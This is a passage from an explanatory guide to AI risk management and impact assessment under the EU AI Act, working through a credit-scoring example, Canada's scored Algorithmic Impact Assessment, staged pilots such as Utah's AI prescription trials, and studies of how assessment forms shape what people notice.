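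The matrix can also fail to show progress. Adding rent records cuts wrong rejections from 2,000 to 1,200, or 1.2% of applications. That still rates a 4, so the score stays at 8. A manager who sees only the score would conclude that the measure achieved nothing, although it spares 800 people a year from wrong rejection.

Defenders of risk matrices usually reply that even a rough ranking helps providers decide where to focus. A provider with 60 possible hazards and data on only five can't measure everything before it starts work. A matrix will at least separate a fault that could deny thousands of people a loan from a misaligned button, and discussing whether a hazard should score 2 or 4 often brings out what different colleagues know.

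This argument justifies using a matrix to decide what to investigate first, but it is weak support for using one to decide on release. If release only required every score to be below 10, both risks above would pass before the provider had done anything about them.

### Measures and the risk that remains

The provider must choose its measures in a set order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
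2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

In the credit case, adding rent records is a design change, sending borderline thin-file applications to a human underwriter is a control, and a warning in the manual is information. The order makes sense because each later kind of measure depends on more people. The underwriter needs time and authority to disagree with the score, and a warning works only if somebody reads it. For the same reason, the provider has to consider what knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have, since the deployer might be a small credit union without a statistician.

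It is less clear how much the provider must spend. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, which suggests that even an expensive fix is compulsory. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it also refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies the legal principle of proportionality to this question, under which more severe risks call for stricter controls, and argues that further guidance is needed.

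A measure can also create risks. Rent records bring more personal data into the score, and some landlords will report payments late or wrongly. The provider should add those hazards to the register.

The provider must then test the system, before sale at the latest, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose it tests the new version on 2,000 thin-file applicants whose repayment it knows, and finds 120 wrong rejections, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 7%. The upper end is below the 8% limit in the register, so release can go ahead. With 12 wrong rejections in a sample of 200, the rate is still 6%, but the interval is roughly 3% to 10%. The upper end is now above the limit, so the provider has to collect more data before release.

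The team has to set the limit before it runs the test, because a team that has already seen a result of 6% will find reasons to accept it. A reader of the file should therefore check that the limit is dated earlier than the test.

The weakest point in Article 9 is that it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgement. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Chambers adds that the Act requires providers to reduce discrimination without prescribing a measure of fairness. One provider could therefore set its limit at 5% and another at 8%. If both tested the same model and got a result of 6%, only the second would sell it, though both could show that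 they had followed the process.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out of the law, since a level that suited loans would make no sense for exam marking or for software that guides a surgeon, and it would go out of date as methods improved. But without a legal number, the provider's reason for its own number matters a great deal. If a provider sets the limit at 8% because the lender's underwriters wrongly reject 8% of thin-file applicants without the model, someone can check and dispute that reason. An unexplained limit might have been chosen only because the product could meet it.

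### Harms to rights are not product defects

The draft standard builds on "product-safety-focused risk management", according to its introduction, and takes some definitions from the medical device standard ISO 14971. In product safety, adding up injuries works fairly well. If a manufacturer cuts burns from its kettle from ten a year to four, the kettle is safer regardless of who is burned.

When rights are at risk, it matters who is wrongly rejected. Suppose that 15,000 of the thin-file applicants rent their homes and the other 5,000, mostly recent migrants, live with relatives and have no rent records. The new version cuts the error rate for renters from 10% to 4%, which leaves 600 wrong rejections. For the others, the rate rises from 10% to 12%, which also makes 600, because the model now counts a missing rent record against an applicant. The total is the same 1,200 as in the register,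 so the release passes its test. But 100 more people in the second group are wrongly rejected every year. If one of them brought a discrimination claim, the improvement for renters would not by itself be an answer to it.

The provider can address this by giving each group its own line and limit. An 8% limit for each group would have stopped the release. Comparing ethnic groups also requires sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the July 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and companies must consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first, restrict access and delete the data promptly. The amendment itself does not require anyone to look for bias.

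Some rights can't sensibly be given an acceptable error rate. Chambers reports that in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An applicant who gets no explanation is denied that right even if the rejection was correct, so it would make little sense for a provider to decide that 2% of applicants may go without one. The provider should record such requirements in the file as conditions the system must meet.

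The draft standard has an annex on fundamental rights, which covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for when interfering with them is acceptable. The annex is "informative", which means it offers guidance and is not a requirement.

### What the frameworks and standards add

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is one of three international documents often used in this work. It is voluntary and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The last three roughly match the steps of Article 9. "Govern" adds internal arrangements, such as who may halt a release and whom staff can tell about a problem. The framework is written for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the lender could follow it too.

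ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. ISO 31000 covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, such as lawsuits or lost customers. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers harm to other people, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". A lender that wrongly rejects an applicant loses only a little interest, so wrong rejections could rank near the bottom of its register of business risks even if they leave thousands of people a year without loans.

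ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and regular reviews. A certification body can check whether an organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it is of little help in judging whether a 6% error rate is acceptable for this model. Chambers describes all three documents as compliance tools, not legal obligations, for companies in the EU, and considers none of them enough on its own. Where they are less demanding than EU law, the AI Act prevails.

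A harmonised European standard has more legal force because it carries a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements it covers. The presumption takes effect once the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to a Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman.

EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, specifies how a provider should set up and maintain a quality management system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital rules, says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but it still has to show separately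 that it meets Article 9.

The standard for Article 9 is further behind. The standards committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In May 2026 the draft went to national standards bodies for comment, with a warning on the cover that it may change without notice. Providers can use the draft as a guide to how experts understand Article 9, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

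Companies in regulated sectors may eventually face less duplication. Orrick notes that the Commission must now ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws.

The committees that write these standards make choices with legal consequences, such as letting each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, and outsiders struggle to follow their work. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

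### Releasing in stages

Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks that show up in data on the system in use. For the credit model, the most important data is on who repays, which takes a year or more to collect. Until then, the provider has to rely on earlier signs, such as complaints, the share of thin-file applicants who get loans and the number of rejections that underwriters overturn. When evidence comes slowly, it makes sense to use the system on only a few people at first.

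A pilot in Utah shows how this can work. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state acne prescriptions that an AI issues without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead reports that the middle stage alone covers 500 patients, with daily reviews.

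The design also limits what can go wrong, because the AI covers only topical treatments, does not handle severe acne, and can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways. In Article 9's terms, those limits are design measures and the physician is a control.

The stages protect well against common errors but much less against rare ones. If 100 patients pass without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A hypothetical weekly sample of 50 prescriptions would have only about a 5% chance of including a fault that affects one prescription in a thousand.

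Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what level would have been too low. Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, set thresholds in advance. Legion's system must hand patients over to a clinician at signs such as suicidality or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 requests afterwards and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine. Legion moves to random monthly samples only after meeting both thresholds. An agreement rate of 96% would fail the first stage, though the two systems treat different conditions and the companies may not count agreement in the same way.

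Utah's approval is also limited. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain state rules for twelve months and expressly does not endorse the technology. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

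A lender could stage its release similarly. Underwriters might confirm every rejection among the first 1,000 thin-file applications, then review rejections after they are issued, and later check only samples. But these reviews would provide weaker evidence than those in the acne pilot, where a physician can see from the patient's photographs how the treatment works. An underwriter can say only whether she would have rejected the applicant too, and she may make the same mistakes as the model.

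### When a change calls for a new assessment

Test results apply only to the version and use that were tested. Utah's agreement reflects this by requiring Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and requiring all parties to sign a written approval for any amendment.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment and can end an older system's exemption from the high-risk rules, so the provider of an older system has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

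Risk management has a lower bar, because Article 9 requires regular review whether or not anything substantial has changed. For the credit model, a provider or lender should reopen the register when any of these things happens:

- The provider retrains the model, adds or drops a data source, or replaces a component. This includes a general-purpose model that another company hosts and may update without much notice.
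- The lender moves its cut-off. If it raises the minimum score from 600 to 640, more people who would have repaid will fall below the line, although nobody has touched the model.
- The lender uses the model for a new product, country or group of customers.
- Monitoring data crosses a limit in the register, such as the 8% for thin-file applicants.
- A complaint or incident reveals a hazard that is not in the register.
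- Conditions change outside the company. In a recession, the link between someone's past payments and future ones may weaken.

Most of these events don't require the provider to start again. It can run the old tests on the new version, with the old limits, and compare the results group by group. If no result is worse and the change has introduced no new hazard, a dated entry in the file is enough. A new data source or a new group of customers needs more, because the old tests could not have covered it. In the credit example, a provider that added rent records and repeated only its original test would have seen the error rate fall from 10% to 6% but missed the applicants who have no rent to report.

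## Writing and scoring the impact assessment

The provider's risk register deals with the credit model. The lender also needs a document about its loan applicants, and from December 2027 Article 27 of the AI Act will require one. The article lists the contents but gives no method for judging them. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire that converts answers into points and the points into an impact level. The form influences which harms the writers notice, and in Canada the score also determines how many experts review the system.

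### What Article 27 requires

Three groups must write a fundamental rights impact assessment: public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The first two groups must write one for every stand-alone high-risk use except critical infrastructure. A city therefore needs an assessment for software that allocates school places, but not for AI that controls its water supply.

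The current text, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, has six required elements. The table applies them to the lender, with invented details.

| Required element | Uninformative entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | "The model supports lending" | Every personal loan application gets a score. The lender rejects scores below 600, but sends all applicants without rent records to an underwriter |
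| The period and frequency of use | "Ongoing" | About 100,000 applications a year from January 2028 to December 2030 |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | "Customers" | 20,000 thin-file applicants a year, of whom 5,000, mostly recent migrants, have no rent records |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | "Possible bias" | In the provider's tests, the model wrongly rejected 12% of creditworthy applicants without rent records and 4% of renters |
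| Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | "Staff oversee the model" | An underwriter has 20 minutes for each case without rent records and can overrule the score |
| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | "Appropriate action" | Applicants can ask for a review within 30 days. The credit director suspends automatic rejections if reviewers overturn more than 5% in a month |

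A reader can check the informative entries against each other. If 5,000 cases a year take 20 minutes each, the lender needs about 1,670 hours of underwriters' time, or roughly one full-time post. If the lender has not budgeted for that post, the oversight it describes will not happen.

The list has some gaps. Its last element covers what the deployer does after something has gone wrong, and human oversight is the only preventive measure the article mentions. The deployer doesn't have to compare the system with the alternatives, consult the people affected or decide whether the use is justified. A careful lender will add that decision to the assessment, with the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it.

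The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when any of the six elements changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. But the provider doesn't know who applies to this lender or how much time its underwriters have, so the lender must write those parts itself. The lender must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the lender to wait for the authority's approval.

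The lender will submit the results on a template questionnaire from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises much of the Act. The law firm activeMind.legal describes the template as under development, so a deployer should check whether it is available before designing its own form. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes key elements for a model template.

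Since the July 2026 amendment, the lender may complete parts of this assessment by citing or copying relevant sections of the data protection impact assessment it must already complete under the GDPR. A reader should check any cited sections, because a section on how the lender secures applicants' data does not cover who loses access to credit.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, covers several things that Article 27 leaves out. It gives guidance on when to do an assessment, who should take part, who approves the result and when to repeat the work. It also recommends recording a system's benefits, foreseeable misuse and possible failures, and considering effects on society as well as on individuals and groups. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) point out in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 already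 requires organisations to assess AI's consequences for individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do this, but it contains only recommendations, and following it creates no presumption that a lender has met Article 27.

### Open questions or a scored form

Assessment forms vary in how much they leave to the writer. Microsoft's 2022 template consists mostly of open questions and tables, such as a table where the writer lists each stakeholder group and the benefits and harms it may experience. The Canadian questionnaire mainly uses fixed options that carry points. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave students one of these two forms or a third from the US CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs, and asked them what was wrong with their form.

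Open questions allow answers that the form's designer did not foresee. A loan officer could write that many recent migrants live with relatives and have no rent to report, which a checklist would probably omit. But the answers also depend on who writes them. One student who used Microsoft's template noted that terms such as "reliability" were poorly defined, so answers could vary with the person and the day. Two lenders might describe the same model so differently that a regulator could not compare their answers.

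Fixed options make comparison easier and let a government attach duties to the result. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye reports that Canadian officials see the score as a way to match the strictness of requirements to the level of risk. Kaye also warns that wrong or misread scores can themselves create risks, especially where users have little guidance. Students complained that yes-or-no questions hid differences between systems, and that they sometimes had to choose one option when several applied.

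The classroom study did not test whether fixed options make assessments more reliable by giving people fewer ways to differ. It compared what students thought before and after the exercise, but did not check whether separate teams gave the same product the same score. A multiple-choice question can require as much judgement as an open one. For example, two people may well disagree about whether losing a loan has a "moderate" or a "high" impact.

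The choice between a scored questionnaire and open questions depends on the purpose of the assessment. If a score will decide which legal duties apply, everyone needs the same questions and the same points for each answer. Open questions are more useful for finding harms that nobody has thought of. An organisation that wants both can answer the open questions first and then score the assessment, so that the options on the form do not limit what people look for.

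### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019. The requirement doesn't apply to companies, but the scoring is public and anyone may reuse it. The table gives the questions and points from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated 28 May 2026.

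| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, who the clients are, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: the type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: rights, health, income, environment, how long effects last | 20 | 52 |
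| Data: personal information, security, quality | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The department works out its level in three steps:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the mitigation points. If it has at least 80% of the 77 available, it takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
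3. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and 76% or more is level IV (very high).

A department needs 62 points for the deduction, because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6. If two departments have systems with the same raw score of 130, but one has 62 mitigation points and the other has 61, only the first gets the deduction.

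| Mitigation points | Share of 77 | Final score | Share of 169 | Level | Outside experts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 130 | 76.9% | IV | At least two |
| 62 | 80.5% | 110.5 | 65.4% | III | At least one |

A one-point difference in the score can therefore halve the number of outside experts who must review the system. The department answers the mitigation questions itself, so describing its safeguards favourably can reduce the outside scrutiny they receive.

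A student in the classroom study noticed that many of the mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed. The department could write the procedure itself, and nothing specified what it had to contain. The point that moves a system into level III could therefore come from a document nobody uses. On paper, a department could also qualify without consulting anyone, because it needs only 62 points and the measures in the other mitigation area are worth up to 67.

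The fixed threshold is simple and gives no credit for a handful of weak measures, but it creates an uneven incentive. A department that raises its mitigation points from 20 to 61 does not lower its score. Many systems also stay at the same level after the deduction. A raw score of 160 falls from 94.7% to 80.5%, which is still level IV, and a raw score of 115 is level III with or without the deduction. The deduction lowers a system from level IV to level III only if its raw score is between 129 and about 149.

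The weights are also open to question. Data carries slightly more points than impact. A system that got every point for decision and impact and none anywhere else would score 60 out of 169, or 35.5%, and count as having a moderate impact. Few real systems would score like that, since those with severe effects on people will usually get points for their data as well. But adding points treats a serious harm and a data problem as interchangeable, much as the risk matrix treats likelihood and severity.

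A reader should therefore look at the points for each area as well as the level, and at which version of the assessment produced them. Kaye describes how officials have added questions and adjusted the points over the years, including a 2023 update on effects by gender, age and other characteristics. As a result, a score from 2022 may not measure the same thing as one from 2026.

### When the answer is unknown

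The instructions tell a department to "select the lowest score option" when it does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer.

Suppose a department scores 122 points on the risk questions it can answer. It can't answer four others, worth up to 12 points in total, because the vendor won't explain how the model uses personal information. If the department chooses the lowest-scoring answers to those four, and they carry no points, its score stays at 122, or 72.2%, which is level III. If it chooses the highest-scoring answers, its score is 134, or 79.3%, which is level IV.

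The rule is easier to defend early in a project. A department first completes the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when it may not have chosen the data or the model, and the rule lets it get a provisional result. It must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into production and publish the final version. By then it should know most of the answers, but the rule has no exception for the second round, so a vendor that still withholds information could keep the score down.

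Anyone filling in or reviewing the form can deal with this by listing every unknown answer and calculating the score both ways. If the two scores fall in different levels, it is safer to apply the higher level's requirements until the answers arrive. Listing unknowns also helps with an open form, where vague wording often obscures them.

### What filling in a form does to people

Johnson and Heidari ran their study in a single 80-minute online class in March 2023. The 38 students, all with some knowledge of machine learning, worked in teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot for general use, and the other half assessed the same technology as a tool for screening job candidates.

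Before and after the exercise, students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety and privacy, and half changed their choice. On a scale from 1 to 5, average concern about such systems rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the average rating of machine learning experts' responsibility for dealing with the problems rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Afterwards, students also proposed more concrete remedies, such as keeping logs to help trace failures.

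The students' new concerns often matched the form they used. Five students named stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's template. Several who used the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18. A form can draw attention to a harm, but the writers may give less thought to harms it leaves out. In the credit case, a question about "ethnicity, sex and age" might lead the lender to test those three characteristics and never think of applicants who live with relatives.

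The study had no comparison group that discussed the product without a form, so some students may have changed their minds because of the discussion or because they answered the same question twice. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe the numbers as suggestive. The students had only a paragraph describing an imaginary product, and nobody could check whether their new worries were justified.

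Some of their complaints are still useful to anyone designing a form. Students who used the Canadian questionnaire didn't understand how their answers became points. One wanted to review a finished draft and see which other choices would lower the score. That would help teams find improvements, but a less honest team could also use it to see which answers to change. The Canadian results page now explains why a system received its level.

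In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied people who assessed systems they had built. Teams at a large audio-streaming company completed 107 assessments of recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems. They used a form with more than two dozen questions and had help from trained colleagues. A researcher also interviewed eight employees. Choosing songs is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but many lenders and employers would recognise the teams' difficulties.

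The teams found specific harms in their own products. One system created compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, which left out newcomers. Recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the company had little data, and fraud checks could wrongly block genuine subscribers. Specific findings like these are more useful than a general statement about bias because an engineer can look for the rule or missing data that causes each harm.

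Teams found it harder to act on the findings. They lacked measures of harm, baselines, and thresholds for stepping in. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Others depended on data from another team and could not make that team fix a problem. Many had no time to run the tests they had identified as necessary. The company's guidance, drawn partly from academic categories of harm, often seemed too vague to act on.

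Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments led to improvements in search and recommendations and reduced the data that some systems used. The researchers did not measure whether users or artists suffered less harm. The study covers one company and only systems that its product teams had selected as high priority, and the researchers helped carry out the assessments. The study's evidence on obstacles is stronger than its evidence on benefits, since employees had little reason to invent difficulties.

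Public bodies in the Netherlands tried the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a set of questions that a mixed group discusses and answers together, usually in about five hours spread over two or three days. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilot projects that began in 2023, one of which was unfinished at the time of the report. Participants included municipalities, provinces, the tax administration and the military police.

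People who had doubted the value of the exercise were pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing how lawyers, technicians and policy staff saw the same system. When outside developers attended, they helped officials understand how the software worked, though some warned that they would have to charge for their time. Sessions had 3 to 20 participants. Very small groups lacked knowledge or raised few critical questions, and in large groups some people did not know why they were there. The report recommends groups of 4 to 8, led by someone independent of the case.

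Several organisations couldn't tell when they had answered a question well enough, and most found some questions ambiguous. Both problems would make it hard for two reviewers to agree on a finished document. Straatman and colleagues accept that the form is not suitable for proving compliance. If the group finds that a project would affect rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to change or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean that the project should go ahead. Straatman and colleagues also worry that a mandatory version could become a "checkbox".

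The pilot probably gives too favourable a picture. The organisations volunteered and chose their own cases, so they were less likely to submit a very controversial system. Almost all of them assessed something they had already built or were already using, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the form guides a new project. Utrecht University, which supervised about half of the projects, generally had no access to the completed documents. The evaluation therefore shows what participants thought of the process, but not whether their answers were accurate.

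None of these studies checked assessments against what later happened to the people affected. Neither did Bogucka and colleagues, who developed an impact assessment template at Nokia Bell Labs with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. A second group of 13 people found that a report based on the template was more complete and covered a wider range of impacts than a conventional one. But they were judging how well the report was written for people like themselves, and someone affected by an AI decision, such as a rejected borrower, might have noticed different gaps.

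### Whom to consult

The Canadian instructions recommend a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the system's design. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. The instructions also direct them to privacy officials and to specialists in diversity and inclusion. Benoit Deshaies, an official in charge of the questionnaire, told Kaye that IT departments had often handled the early assessments, and that technical staff may lack the background to judge legal or social effects. He and his colleague Dawn Hall said the assessments improved when departments involved a wider range of people.

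All of these people work for the organisation. Article 27 does not require a deployer to consult anyone outside it, although Recital 96 in the Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Article 35(9) of the GDPR is somewhat firmer. It requires an organisation to seek, "where appropriate", the views of the people whose data it processes, or of their representatives.

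In practice, these people are easy to leave out. In the classroom, a student played the users. Some Dutch organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add to the sessions. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not settle how an assessment can involve people who may have experienced harm.

In the credit example, a debt adviser who works with recent migrants could have warned the provider in a short conversation that many of them have no rent records. The lender could also learn from rejected applicants, complaints and branch staff who explain rejections. It should do this before it signs the contract or sets the cut-off.

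That knowledge has to enter the document in a form that someone can trace. "We consulted stakeholders" does not show whether anyone listened. The Canadian form has questions about whom the department consulted, at what stage, whether they raised concerns and how it will deal with the feedback. For the lender, a good entry might look like this:

- **Source:** two advisers at a migrant support charity, interviewed in March, before the contract.
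- **What they reported:** many clients live with relatives and pay no formal rent.
- **Check:** the provider tested this group separately and found a 12% rate of wrong rejections.
- **Response:** an underwriter decides all these cases, and the lender will compare the results after six months.
- **Disagreement:** the advisers wanted the lender to drop rent records from the score. It kept them because they helped other applicants.

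The last line shows the charity that the lender rejected its main request and gives a reason the charity can challenge. The lender should send the entry back to the advisers before finishing the assessment, in case it has misunderstood them.

Publishing an assessment can bring in people whom the organisation did not think to ask. Kaye describes an unusually detailed analysis that Canada's immigration department published alongside its assessment of a tool that sorts young people's work permit applications. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, and his colleagues learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Earlier requests for such analyses had mostly failed. Lawyers who see many of these cases can compare the published description with what happens to their clients.

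## Turning duties into criteria that can be checked

An impact assessment can be complete and carefully scored and still miss the harm that matters most. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem to the idea of an "impact". The paper distinguishes a harm, such as an illness or a lost job, which happens to a person, from an impact, which is a stand-in that an organisation can measure, compare and act on. People have to construct these stand-ins, and a badly chosen one can improve while the harm gets worse.

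### Impacts that miss the harm

An environmental assessor estimates how much more polluted a river will be if a project is built than if it isn't. The assessor does not measure the illnesses and spoiled crops that make the pollution matter. Specialists can often link the pollution to these harms, because chemists know how a toxin moves through groundwater and doctors know what it does to the body. But they can get the link wrong. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of official limits on lead, which once allowed exposure later found to affect children's thinking and behaviour.

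The gap was wider in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. It predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff did not investigate, and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care if staff did. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that neither event is abuse. A child nobody reports may be in danger, and a family that depends on public services leaves more records than one that doesn't. An assessment that checked only how accurately the software predicted these events could have rated it well.

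In 2018, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar. The consultants listed security among the affected rights, because accounts that spread hate speech "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The assessment still had some effect. Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military after the assessment and a public outcry.

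An organisation can't easily tell when its list of impacts is complete. It could compare the list with the harms its system causes, but it relies on the assessment to find those harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when people with different kinds of knowledge, including those affected, agree that the list is adequate, and when somebody has the power to demand changes. Such agreement doesn't prove that the list is complete, but it gives the organisation a reasonable point to stop.

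### Three questions about validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises one of their main conclusions, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. For example, an impact ratio may be good evidence about who gets past a CV screen but poor evidence about who gets hired.

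*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies three kinds of validity to the evaluation of AI systems. A reader can turn each into a question about an assessment.

| Kind of validity | What it means | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The assessment covers everything that matters, including what is hard to measure | Which people or harms does it leave out? |
| Construct | The result reflects the quality it is named after | What else could have produced this result? |
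| Criterion | The result matches or predicts separate evidence | What independent record has anyone compared it with? |

In "criterion validity", "criterion" means an outside outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, rather than a stated test with a threshold.

Content validity is the easiest to question, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that anyone can question it. If the retailer from the earlier example tests its ranking software for differences by sex and ethnicity, a shop worker might well notice that the tests don't cover applicants with gaps in employment after an illness.

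Construct validity requires more thought. Software that puts women and men forward at the same rate may be treating them alike, or it may be undervaluing women. It could be undervaluing them if, for example, the job advert discouraged all but the most experienced women, so that the women who applied were stronger on average than the men.

Checking criterion validity requires new data. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) cites a health care algorithm, in use since at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, so white patients got more help. Finding this required comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. The retailer has no comparable record for the applicants it turns away, just as a lender has none for rejected borrowers. It could ask two recruiters who cannot see the scores to read 100 randomly chosen CVs from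 the bottom half of the ranking. If they would have interviewed 30 of those applicants, a low rank is weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. However, the recruiters may have the same biases as the software, especially if the provider trained it on recruiters' past decisions.

### From a duty to a criterion in five steps

Suppose the retailer has a duty to ensure that "the system is fair to applicants". This is not yet a criterion, but the retailer can make part of it checkable in five steps:

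1. State the claim. When people apply for shop jobs, the software does not put forward one sex at a much lower rate than the other.
2. Choose the measure. The retailer will use the impact ratio, with "put forward" meaning that the applicant appears among the names recruiters actually read.
3. Name the evidence. The retailer will use the software's records of every application from January to December, including rejected ones, together with the sex that applicants gave on a voluntary form and the number who left it blank.
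4. Fix the threshold beforehand. The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.8.
5. Say what counts as failure. The system fails if the lower end is below 0.8 or if more than 10% of applicants left the form blank. Recruiters then stop using the ranking for shop jobs until the retailer has found the cause and dealt with it.

If there were 3,000 applicants, about half of them women, and the system put forward about 30% of the men, it would need an observed ratio of about 0.9 to pass. With only 40 applicants it would almost certainly fail, because the interval would be too wide. That failure would mean only that the retailer has not shown the software to be fair. The retailer should record whether it found this or evidence that the software is unfair.

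Most of the disagreement will be about the claim and the measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest turning a value into a number in two stages. The organisation first asks what purpose the idea of fairness serves in the setting and chooses a specific meaning that suits it, then looks for a measure of that meaning. In lending, it could compare the rates at which groups get loans, or the rates at which the model wrongly approves or correctly approves people in each group. In almost all real cases, no model can equalise all of these. Even if the organisation publishes every measure, someone still has to decide which result is unacceptable. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe, equal approval rates sometimes left a disadvantaged group worse off, because people received loans they couldn't repay.

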